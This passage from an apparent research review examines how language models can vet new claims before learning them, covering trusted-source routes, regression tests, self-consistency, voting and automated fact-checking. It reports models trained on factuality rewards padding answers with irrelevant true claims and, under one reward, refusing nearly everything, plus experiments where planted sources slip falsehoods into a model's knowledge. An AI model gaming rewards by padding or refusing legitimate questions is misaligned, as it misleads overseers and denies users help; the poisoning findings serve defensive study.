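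These results seem inconsistent with phi4's 99% acceptance of sourced new facts. The most likely explanation is that Metales and Grabenheinrich gave phi4 a single sentence stating the fact and vouched for it, whereas the evidence about real events came from the references in Wikipedia articles. The 99% is therefore probably a best case.

### Letting a trusted source overrule the other checks

Judges and the prior-conflict check both block legitimate updates, so Metales and Grabenheinrich added an exception. When the prior-conflict check holds back a claim but a trusted source states the same value, the model learns the claim without consulting the judge. The table shows results with a simulated judge that is right 90% of the time and trusted sources for half of the true claims.

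| Checks in use | Updates learned | New facts learned | Known-fact falsehoods absorbed | Falsehoods per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and prior conflict | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Both, plus the source route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

When every true claim had sources, the model learned 98% of the updates, and falsehoods fell to 18 per 1,000. The source route helped real judges even more, because they had been rejecting many updates. With phi4 as the judge, the share of updates learned rose from 19% with the judge alone to 47% with the full system, while falsehoods fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000.

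No falsehood entered through the source route in any of these runs, because the researchers had given no falsehood a matching source. When they planted sources for 10% of the falsehoods about known facts, the route admitted 4 falsehoods per run, and the total rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. When they planted sources for 30%, the route admitted 18 per run, the total reached 65 per 1,000, and the model now believed 29% of the falsehoods about known facts instead of 8%. The judge alone let in 41 per 1,000 in the same runs, so somewhere between 10% and 30%, adding the source route became worse than using only the judge.

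The comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because the simulated judge did not use the sources, so planting them could not affect it. Phi4 accepted 30% of updates that had a source and Llama 3.2 accepted 40%, and a falsehood with a planted source looks just like such an update. A falsehood with a planted source would presumably be accepted even more often if it were about an unknown person, because phi4 readily accepted sourced claims about people it had no information on.

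When 30% of the sourced updates came with an outdated source that still gave the old value, the model learned 48% of the updates instead of 63%, but it learned no additional falsehoods.

### Why testing the model afterwards did not help

The remaining check measured how learning affected the model. In software engineering, a regression test confirms that a change has not broken something that used to work. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) applies this idea to continual learning by shrinking or rejecting any update that reduces the model's earlier performance too much. Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected such a test to be their main safeguard. After each chunk of training, they measured how far the model's preference for the right answer had weakened on up to 200 known facts unrelated to the chunk. They took the stopping thresholds from Abraham Wald's sequential test and calibrated the test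 against the ordinary drift that occurs when a model learns only true claims. If the damage was too great, they undid all the training on that chunk.

With a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time, the test undid about 38 chunks per run. The share of new facts the model learned fell from 67% without the test to 40% with it, while the proportion of falsehoods in what it learned fell only from 15.3% to 14.7%. The model learned fewer falsehoods only because it learned less of everything, which a developer could achieve by training it more gently.

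Learning that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome hardly changes the model's answers about chemistry or football, so a test made of unrelated questions cannot detect the false claim. When a chunk fails the test, the result doesn't show which of the 16 claims was responsible, so undoing the chunk removes the true claims too. A simplified version of *STABLE*, with no judge, had the same problem and undid 94 of 100 chunks when half the claims were false.

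This seems to conflict with Clemente and colleagues' finding that contradictions destroyed most of a small model's unrelated facts, but the training method probably explains the difference. Metales and Grabenheinrich repeated earlier claims during training and penalised the model for departing from its original answers on a set of known facts, which both limit the damage. More severe damage would not necessarily have helped the test, because legitimate updates also cause damage. Systems that learned most of the 100 updates kept 91% to 93% of the old facts the researchers had set aside, while the system that blocked most of the updates kept 97%.

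A test using questions closely related to each claim might do better, though the researchers did not try one. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that improbable words spread into related answers. The test would also pick up this spread, so a surprising claim could fail it even if it were true.

### The checks compared

The table covers the three models and the two local judges. "Source match" assumes that attackers cannot plant or copy sources.

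| Signal | What it measures | Falsehood about a known fact | Falsehood about something unknown | True new fact | Legitimate update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Is the claim improbable? | Selects it | Selects it | Selects it | Selects it |
| Prior conflict | Does it contradict the original model? | Holds back 71–81% | Holds back 29–34% | Holds back 27–33% | Holds back 67–84% |
| Judge | Does another model approve it? | Rejects 94–96% | Rejects nearly all | Accepts 65–99% with a source, none without | Accepts 30–40% with a source, 1–4% without |
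| Source match | Does a trusted source state the same value? | No match | No match | Accepts if a source exists | Accepts if a current source exists |
| Regression test | Did unrelated knowledge suffer? | No useful signal | No useful signal | Can discard it with its chunk | Can discard it with its chunk |

In the prior-conflict row, the figures for falsehoods about unknown things and for true new facts are almost the same. No signal in the table resolves whether a new, unsourced claim about something the model has never met is true. Combining the checks helped in every setting with trustworthy sources, but their errors may overlap. The two local judges accepted 42 falsehoods about known facts. The prior-conflict check would have caught 62% of these, compared with 77% of all falsehoods about known facts. This is weak evidence of overlap, because the 42 include only 28 distinct claims.

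The models were tiny by the standards of late 2026. Doubling the size from 1.5 to 3 billion weights did not improve the separation between falsehoods and new facts, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. All the claims were single short facts, and the falsehoods about known facts were mechanical rewrites, which may be easier or harder to catch than a rumour that people believe. The figures for judges come from only three models answering in one word and are the most likely to change with better models, though even a better judge would need something to check the claim against.

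## Whether a model can check a claim against its own knowledge

When a new claim comes with no document, the only thing left to check it against is what the model already knows. Prior conflict uses very little of that knowledge, since it compares the claim with a single answer. A more thorough check would ask the model many questions around the claim, such as whether the background is right, whether the process it describes could work, and what else would have to be true. That might catch even a falsehood about something the model has never met. The argument for this kind of self-checking has three premises:

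1. Most of what the model believes is true.
2. A false claim usually conflicts with some of those true beliefs, if not directly then through its consequences.
3. The model can find the conflict when somebody asks it to look.

If all three hold, a claim that passes the questioning is more likely to be true than one that fails. They can have exceptions, but they must hold often enough for the kind of claim being checked, and all three are less likely to hold for new claims.

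### Where there is no conflict to find

A model's knowledge is more accurate on subjects that people have written more about. Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on events from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were both over 90% accurate on closing prices for the S&P 500. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time on the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and neither model was reliable on winning lottery numbers for any year. A model's knowledge of well-covered subjects is mostly true, but a new claim is often about a subject with little or no coverage. Asking a second company's model helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Even on closing prices, the two companies' models made errors on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

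A false claim is more likely to conflict with what a model knows if a lot follows from the claim. If someone claims that a yearly flu vaccine cut dementia diagnoses by 20%, a model can compare the size of the effect with what it knows about the causes of dementia. If someone claims that the bakery on Mill Street is closed on Mondays, general knowledge about bakeries won't contradict it. The same is true of most claims about names, dates, prices and appointments. Self-checking is therefore most likely to succeed with claims about how something works, and *Autolearn* tested it on that kind of claim.

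### Real discoveries and plausible fabrications

Kang-Sin Choi, who proposed the self-study system *Autolearn* in April 2026, gave 60 short science passages to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. Twenty restated things the model knew, 20 reported real discoveries from after its training cutoff, and 20 were fabrications written to pass for discoveries, for example by swapping one mechanism for another or exaggerating a number.

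The system first sets aside passages that are unsurprising to the model, which removed all 20 familiar ones. For each remaining passage, the model writes a chain of questions and answers with the passage in view, and more surprising passages get longer chains. Some questions cover background that the passage assumes. Others check each step of its mechanism, such as whether a certain protein can bind to a certain receptor. The rest are about what else would follow if the passage were true. The prompt excludes questions about whether the reported events happened, because the model may lack information about recent events.

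The same model then judges each answer without seeing the passage. The chain continues after a wrong answer about background but ends at the first failure on a mechanism or a consequence. The number of checks passed, $k$, controls how strongly the model trains on the passage, through a setting of the training algorithm:

$$\beta_2 = 0.999 \cdot r^{k},$$

where $r$ is a number just below 1. The algorithm scales each weight change by an average over past steps, and a lower $\beta_2$ shortens that average, so the weights should adapt faster to passages that passed more checks.

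The checks barely separated discoveries from fabrications. (Choi left one fabrication out of the comparison because it overlapped with a familiar passage.)

| | 20 real discoveries | 19 fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 14 (70%) | 13 (68%) |
| Mean share of checks passed | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Entered training | 20 | 19 |

A developer who accepted only the passages that passed every check would have a coverage of 70% and a false-acceptance rate of 68%. That divides the odds that a passage is false by 1.02, compared with 12 for the verifier in the first section's worked example. The test used so few passages that it could have missed a modest ability in the model. But the results were also unstable. One real discovery passed one of two checks in one run and all 18 in another.

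The system didn't reject anything. Every flagged passage passed at least one check, and the training data included the full text of all 40. Adjusting the training strength had no detectable effect either, since setting $r$ to 1, which switches the adjustment off, gave nearly identical results. When a chain broke, the system added a note that the model was uncertain about the claim. Such a note probably does little to offset the passage, because warning labels achieved little in other experiments.

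Choi explains that the model often gives plausible answers from general knowledge without really testing what the passage says. This questioning also can't catch a false conclusion when every step leading to it is possible, because good fabrications, like real discoveries, describe things that could happen. Suppose an article says that a drug relieved pain in a trial. The drug may well be able to reach the brain and block the right receptor, and blocking that receptor may well reduce pain, but none of this shows that the patients in the trial felt better.

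Qwen3-14B is a small model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one would probably find more conflicts, but only where conflicts exist. Choi found that a 3-billion-weight model couldn't tell the two groups apart at all. A 32-billion-weight model was stricter and produced only 90 training items instead of 272, but a stricter verifier isn't necessarily better at telling true from false.

*Autolearn* also reports some success in teaching facts through questions and answers. Choi asked the model 50 times which material a newly reported graphene semiconductor is grown on. It answered correctly 6% of the time before training, 28% after training on the plain text and 54% after training on the questions and answers. The average gain over 21 such questions was much smaller. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 29.3% with plain text and to 31.1% with questions and answers, and the model became significantly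 worse at three of the questions after the question-and-answer training. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples teach a fact better than one repeated sentence. Questions and answers about a made-up claim would presumably teach it well too.

Some evidence suggests that light training on the fabrications did little harm. At the setting where *Autolearn* did best, the model avoided the false answer on about 10 of 19 questions about the fabrications, up from 8 before training. Training on plain text with no checking raised the number to 9, so the checks can't explain much of this result.

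### Recognising a fact and judging a new one

Models can often recognise a right answer that they can't produce. A model may fail to name a country's capital but still say yes when asked whether the correct city is the capital. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. It seems to give some reason to think self-checking could work, because the model may have learned more than its answers show. The gap exists for puzzles because checking a solution takes less work than finding one, while for facts it is more like the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering it.

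To study the gap between recognising facts and stating them, Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six areas, such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact. While training eight models on these sentences, they tested whether each model could state a fact, confirm it and reject a false alternative. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and the training loss did not show when this happened. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models. After a fact was updated, though, the larger models were the ones that tended to confirm both the old answer and the new one.

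But the models recognised these facts only because they had trained on them. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Neither exists, yet a model that had read the sentences often enough would still confirm the claim, so the test measured exposure. Since recognition comes before unprompted recall, a model that has read a rumour a few times might confirm it in a self-check before it would mention it on its own.

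When facts are well covered in its training data, a model's exposure to a claim is a decent guide to whether the claim is true. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 confirmed 80% of correct scores from that period and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If the two judgements are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 70% of such disputes, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. As a verifier, it has a coverage of 80% and a false-acceptance rate of 12%, so when it accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is false fall by a factor of nearly 7.

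That advantage disappears for a game played last night. The commercial models could neither state nor recognise facts with too little coverage, and an event after the cutoff has none. The model can judge only whether a score is plausible. If the true score and the false one are equally plausible, it accepts both at the same rate. Whether that rate is 90% or 10%, its acceptance doesn't change the odds that a score is true.

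Checking plausibility can rule out absurd claims, but the false claims that matter are seldom absurd. Davidson and colleagues tested near misses, false claims that are close to the truth, by asking models whether a song had held a given position on the weekly US song chart in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. An outdated claim is the same kind of near miss. Letting the models reason for longer did not meaningfully improve their overall accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

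### Taking a vote among the model's own answers

A model's answer can vary between attempts, so a single answer may be wrong by chance. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses repeated attempts to train the model. For each question, the model writes 64 answers with some randomness, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then rewards answers that match it, so the method needs no answer key.

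It worked very well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of 500 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the five other models in the main comparison gained between 1 and 5 points. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the gains depend on the model already being suited to the task. A general 7-billion-weight Qwen model gained 21.3 points on the same 500 mathematics problems but only 0.3 on a set of logic puzzles, where it started at 1.5%.

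The mathematics results are less encouraging for new facts than they look. At the start of training on AIME, the label chosen by vote was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 5 but the vote picks 3. An answer of 8 doesn't match 3, so it correctly gets no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a lucky hit. Lucky hits were common because the wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total.

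When a model decides whether to accept a claim, the only possible answers are "true" and "false", so a wrong label makes every reward wrong and lucky hits are impossible. If the vote wrongly comes out "true", for example, answers of "true" are rewarded and answers of "false" are not.

Taking more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose a single answer to a true-or-false question is correct with probability $p$, and the answers are independent. For an odd number of votes $m$, the majority is correct with probability

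$$\sum_{i=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{i} p^{i}(1-p)^{m-i}.$$

| Chance that one answer is correct | Majority of 5 correct | Majority of 65 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. Random sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of votes increases, but extra votes don't correct a model that favors the wrong answer. Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell whether the model has this bias, because a large wrong majority looks as reliable as a large right one.

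Training on the votes then strengthens whichever way the model leaned at the start. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why. If the model gives the majority answer probability $p$, the most that one round of training can do is raise it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is greater than 1 whether or not the answer is right. Repeated rounds push the probability towards 1.

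He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems in this way. At first it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings they found delayed this collapse to around 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it. They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

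Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance stabilised when the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong labels, but voting is only needed when there is no answer key. The number of problems matters too. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to the way training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

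Small training sets avoid collapse, but the labels can still be wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, and trained the model on those answers. Within 100 steps none of the labels was correct, but the model's scores on separate mathematics tests went up. A rise in test scores after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right. Wrong labels may not matter much when the goal is to teach a model to reason, but they do matter when deciding whether to store a fact.

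### Choosing the beliefs that fit together best

Voting treats each question separately. Internal coherence maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, labels a whole set of claims as true or false together. It looks for the labels that best support one another, using the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I.$$

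Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, $I$ counts the contradictions among the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The contradiction count discourages trivial solutions such as labeling every claim true.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the method starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps a change that doesn't improve the score to avoid getting stuck. Because the method can revisit earlier labels, poor starting labels do only moderate harm.

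Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, it was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for the correct labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it was 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. The researchers were suspicious of these results, so they reran the experiment on files with the labels removed.

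*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of using coherence. When correct labels are scarce, one needs a prior expectation about which answers are likely, and a model trained on an enormous body of text provides the best available. The most coherent set of answers is the one to which this model assigns the highest probability as a whole. This is a good reason to use coherence to draw out what the training data already support, but it gives much less reason to trust coherence on facts that came after those data.

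Wen and colleagues built a case in which the method had to fail. They declared that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. Accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned pointed to that preference. The bakery's opening hours are in the same position, and there coherence can even favour the false answer. Take four statements:

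- The bakery on Mill Street is closed on Mondays.
- The bakery on Mill Street is open on Mondays.
- On Monday morning its door is locked to customers.
- On Monday morning customers can walk in.

There are 16 ways to label these statements as true or false, but only two are consistent. Either the bakery is closed and the door is locked, or it is open and customers can walk in. Within each set, every label is easy to predict from the other three. If the model has learned that many bakeries close on Mondays, it might give each label a probability of 0.97 in the "closed" set and 0.95 in the "open" set. The log probabilities sum to −0.12 and −0.21, so the method selects "closed", even though this bakery opens every day. Adding more statements about Mondays increases the false set's lead.

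A legitimate update is even harder to check. In January 2026, Alex Chriss ran PayPal, answered to its board as chief executive and was the only person in that job. Beliefs to that effect still support one another after 1 March. To accept the announcement about Enrique Lores, the model has to give up all of them, whereas to keep them it only has to reject one statement. A coherence check favours the old beliefs because they were once true and so fit together, but it would also favour a well-constructed conspiracy theory. Krestnikov's small models had a similar weakness, as they did not reliably favour correct mathematics over a single consistent false rule.

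Even when the model knows the truth, the most coherent labels may match something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods that work without labels for the task, including a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. In one test, they asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were accurate, and almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, they added a remark to mathematics problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods.

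Errors that many people share are a related danger, because a model learns them from many pages that agree. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that their simplified methods may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

A self-check would still be useful if the model's confidence showed which of its verdicts to ignore. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. The methods should have given the value judgements middling scores, but they scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has the correct labels, such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

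## Automated fact-checking against documents

A model with no information about a claim can still search for documents about it. In automated fact-checking, a program searches Wikipedia, the web or some other collection, and a language model judges whether the results support the claim. Most current systems are based on two earlier ones. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, and *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second, called SAFE. Both teams wanted to grade long answers written by models, but the same procedure can check a news article before a model learns from it.

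### One sentence, step by step

Suppose an article says, "The bakery that opened last week in the old post office on Mill Street sells rye bread and is closed on Mondays." All of this is true except the Monday closing, since the bakery is open every day.

The system first splits the sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information:

1. The bakery opened last week.
2. It is in the old post office on Mill Street.
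3. It sells rye bread.
4. It is closed on Mondays.

Splitting is necessary because sentences are often only partly right. In biographies written by ChatGPT, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence and found both supported and unsupported pieces in 40% of the sentences. But *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the splitting program may change a false claim into a true one. Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims. If the article had said that a staff shortage caused the Monday closing, the system might check the shortage and the closing but not the causal link.

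Next, the system rewrites each claim to make sense on its own. It replaces "it" with "the bakery on Mill Street", preferably with the name of the town, and "last week" with a date, because a model that learned "the bakery opened last week" would be wrong within days. SAFE uses one model call for this rewriting and another to drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, reads the surrounding sentences while extracting claims and skips statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions.

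The next step is to search for documents. Suppose the search finds a newspaper article reporting that a bakery opened at 12 Mill Street on Tuesday, and a 2024 town directory listing a post office at that address. Checking claim 2 requires both documents, and a search may easily find only one. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim.

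The judge gives each claim a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The newspaper supports claim 1. Together, the two documents support claim 2, but a judge could wrongly treat the directory as refuting it, because the directory lists a post office at the bakery's address. Neither document mentions bread or opening hours, so claims 3 and 4 should get "not enough information".

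Finally, the system combines the verdicts. FActScore takes the share of supported claims,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $A_y$ is the set of claims in the text $y$ and $C$ is the collection of documents. The bakery sentence scores 50%. The formula gives every claim equal weight and assumes that the documents do not contradict one another. *FactReasoner* (2025) drops the second assumption and calculates probabilities from the logical relations between claims and documents. An average is useful for grading a writer, but an acceptance decision needs the separate verdicts, so that a model can learn claims 1 and 2 without the other two.

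### Accuracy and cost

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check each biography. Their automatic version estimated a model's average score with an error of less than 2%. Individual verdicts can be less reliable than that figure suggests, because true claims marked false and false claims marked true offset each other in an average. Each of those errors matters if a model uses the verdicts to choose what to learn.

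The automatic methods can be slow. SAFE may need 13 calls for one claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run them and one for the verdict. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking claims one by one can take more than 100 seconds per response, and instead uses a single model trained to extract and check all the claims together. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves searches by having the model first judge the claims it is confident about, and collects whole web pages as evidence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group related claims, search only when unsure and reuse what it finds.

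Zheng and colleagues compared these approaches on 6,954 human-labelled claims. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that weights performance on supported and unsupported claims equally. FIRE is a system that decides after each search whether to search again.

| System | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
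| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | none | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 42.1% | 72.2 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If it also accepted every supported claim, its approval would divide the odds that a claim is unsupported by only 2.8, compared with 12 for the verifier in the first section's worked example. Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well from memory, so many of the claims must have been about things a large model already knows. Its memory would not help it check last week's news.

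EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it was confident about and 80% of those it was unsure about, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. For "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", a search may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to mix up. Skipping the search when the model is confident also seems risky because the model may reject true new facts, as ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture suggests.

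Results on real-world claims are also modest. The 2025 contest on AVeriTeC, a collection of such claims, required systems to use open models on a single graphics card and finish each claim within a minute. The winner scored 33.17%, according to the organisers' report, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025). *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a correct verdict counts only if the system also retrieved good enough evidence, so the score is lower than plain accuracy would be. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the contest scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

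Pavlíček and colleagues traced the source of the errors using a 9-billion-weight Qwen model and 293 claims. They first limited the search to small collections of passages that human annotators had picked as evidence. One search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81% and 74% on two sets of Wikipedia-based claims and 65% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them.

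In 15 of the 33 cases the judge itself abstained. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch poorly justified verdicts overturned it. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found the sentence that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected no supporting passage, so they changed the answer to "not enough information".

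Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the search covered all of Wikipedia or a large web archive. Among the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those for which annotators had found no evidence, presumably because a search through 20 million passages nearly always finds something that looks relevant. Letting the model plan further searches did not recover the lost accuracy. The model is small and the team had used the same claims during development, so the exact figures may differ for other systems.

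Other errors come from how the claim is worded or how the evidence is presented. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that systems often failed to match an informal paraphrase of a scientific finding with the formal text needed to check it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the input grew longer and depended on where the evidence appeared in the prompt.

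### Supported is not true, and not found is not false

A document can support a false claim, because the document itself may be wrong. Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether a chosen source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, because sources conflict. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, an article on PayPal's own site supported its answer.

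The choice of source can change many verdicts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rechecked claims from model-written biographies. Passages from each person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported.

Another mistake is to treat a failed search as a refutation. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence does not settle it. People sometimes miss this too. Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page did not mention it, although the newspaper's page did. *LLMpedia* (2026) tells its judge to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and warns that without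 this rule a judge confuses missing evidence with refutation and overcounts false claims.

Silence can still be informative. Let $e$ be the share of true claims for which a search finds support, and suppose for simplicity that searches on false claims find nothing either way. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by

$$\frac{1}{1-e}.$$

For well-documented subjects, $e$ might be 0.9, so a search that finds nothing raises the odds that the claim is false tenfold. For news a few hours old, $e$ might be 0.1, and the odds rise by only 11%. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, searches at $e = 0.9$ find nothing for 370 claims, 81% of which are false. At $e = 0.1$, they find nothing for 930, of which only 32% are false. A system that treats "not found" as "false" would therefore be wrong about two thirds of the time when it rejects new claims. Developers who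 test it only on old claims may never notice the problem.

Even for older claims, $e$ can be well below 1. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, but for 33 of those claims the archive contained none of the cited pages.

Sometimes a claim's absence from the documents does justify a verdict of "false". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) instructs models to give a definite negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, including the time period. For example, a complete list of PayPal's chief executives up to February 2026 shows that Lores had not held the job by then, but it doesn't show whether he held it in March.

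### Fact-checking verdicts as a training reward

Developers also use these verdicts to train models to be more accurate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) applied this to long answers. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J,$$

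where $J$ is a judge's score for relevance and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of detail and relevance.

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this method and four others but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with each method and found almost no improvement over the untrained model. They did only one training run per method, with smaller budgets than the original papers used, so longer training might give better results.

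The reward counts true claims even if they have nothing to do with the question, so a model can raise its score by padding its answers. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.48 from the first term, and adding 10 true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.65. Amatya and colleagues found such padding in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward. But the other methods that gave long answers produced at least as much padding, so the training had not clearly made it worse.

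These rewards put new facts at a disadvantage, because a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. Two of the researchers checked 300 verdicts by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to leave out true statements that are hard to find online, probably including the most recent ones.

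Some methods reward the model for declining to answer. *KnowRL* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when $2p - (1-p) > 1$, or $p > 2/3$. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, training without a preparatory stage led the model to refuse nearly everything. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching by basing the reward on what the original model already knew. Training therefore takes fewer resources, but the reward can't be used to verify facts from after the cutoff.

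### Judges that override the document

A judge given the right document may still follow its own beliefs. Metales and Grabenheinrich's judges rejected updates from a source they had been told to trust. When Lee and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with false ones, many judges still relied on their own beliefs.

When the reference answer was false, the judge's errors were mostly rejections of answers that matched it. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the researchers had changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge rejected the candidate answer "Bing Russell" on the grounds that the reference was wrong. On science questions, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the answers that matched a plausible replacement, but only 14% of those that matched a random one.

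Lee and colleagues also replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer, and accuracy hardly fell. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions as long as the reference did not contradict their own answers.

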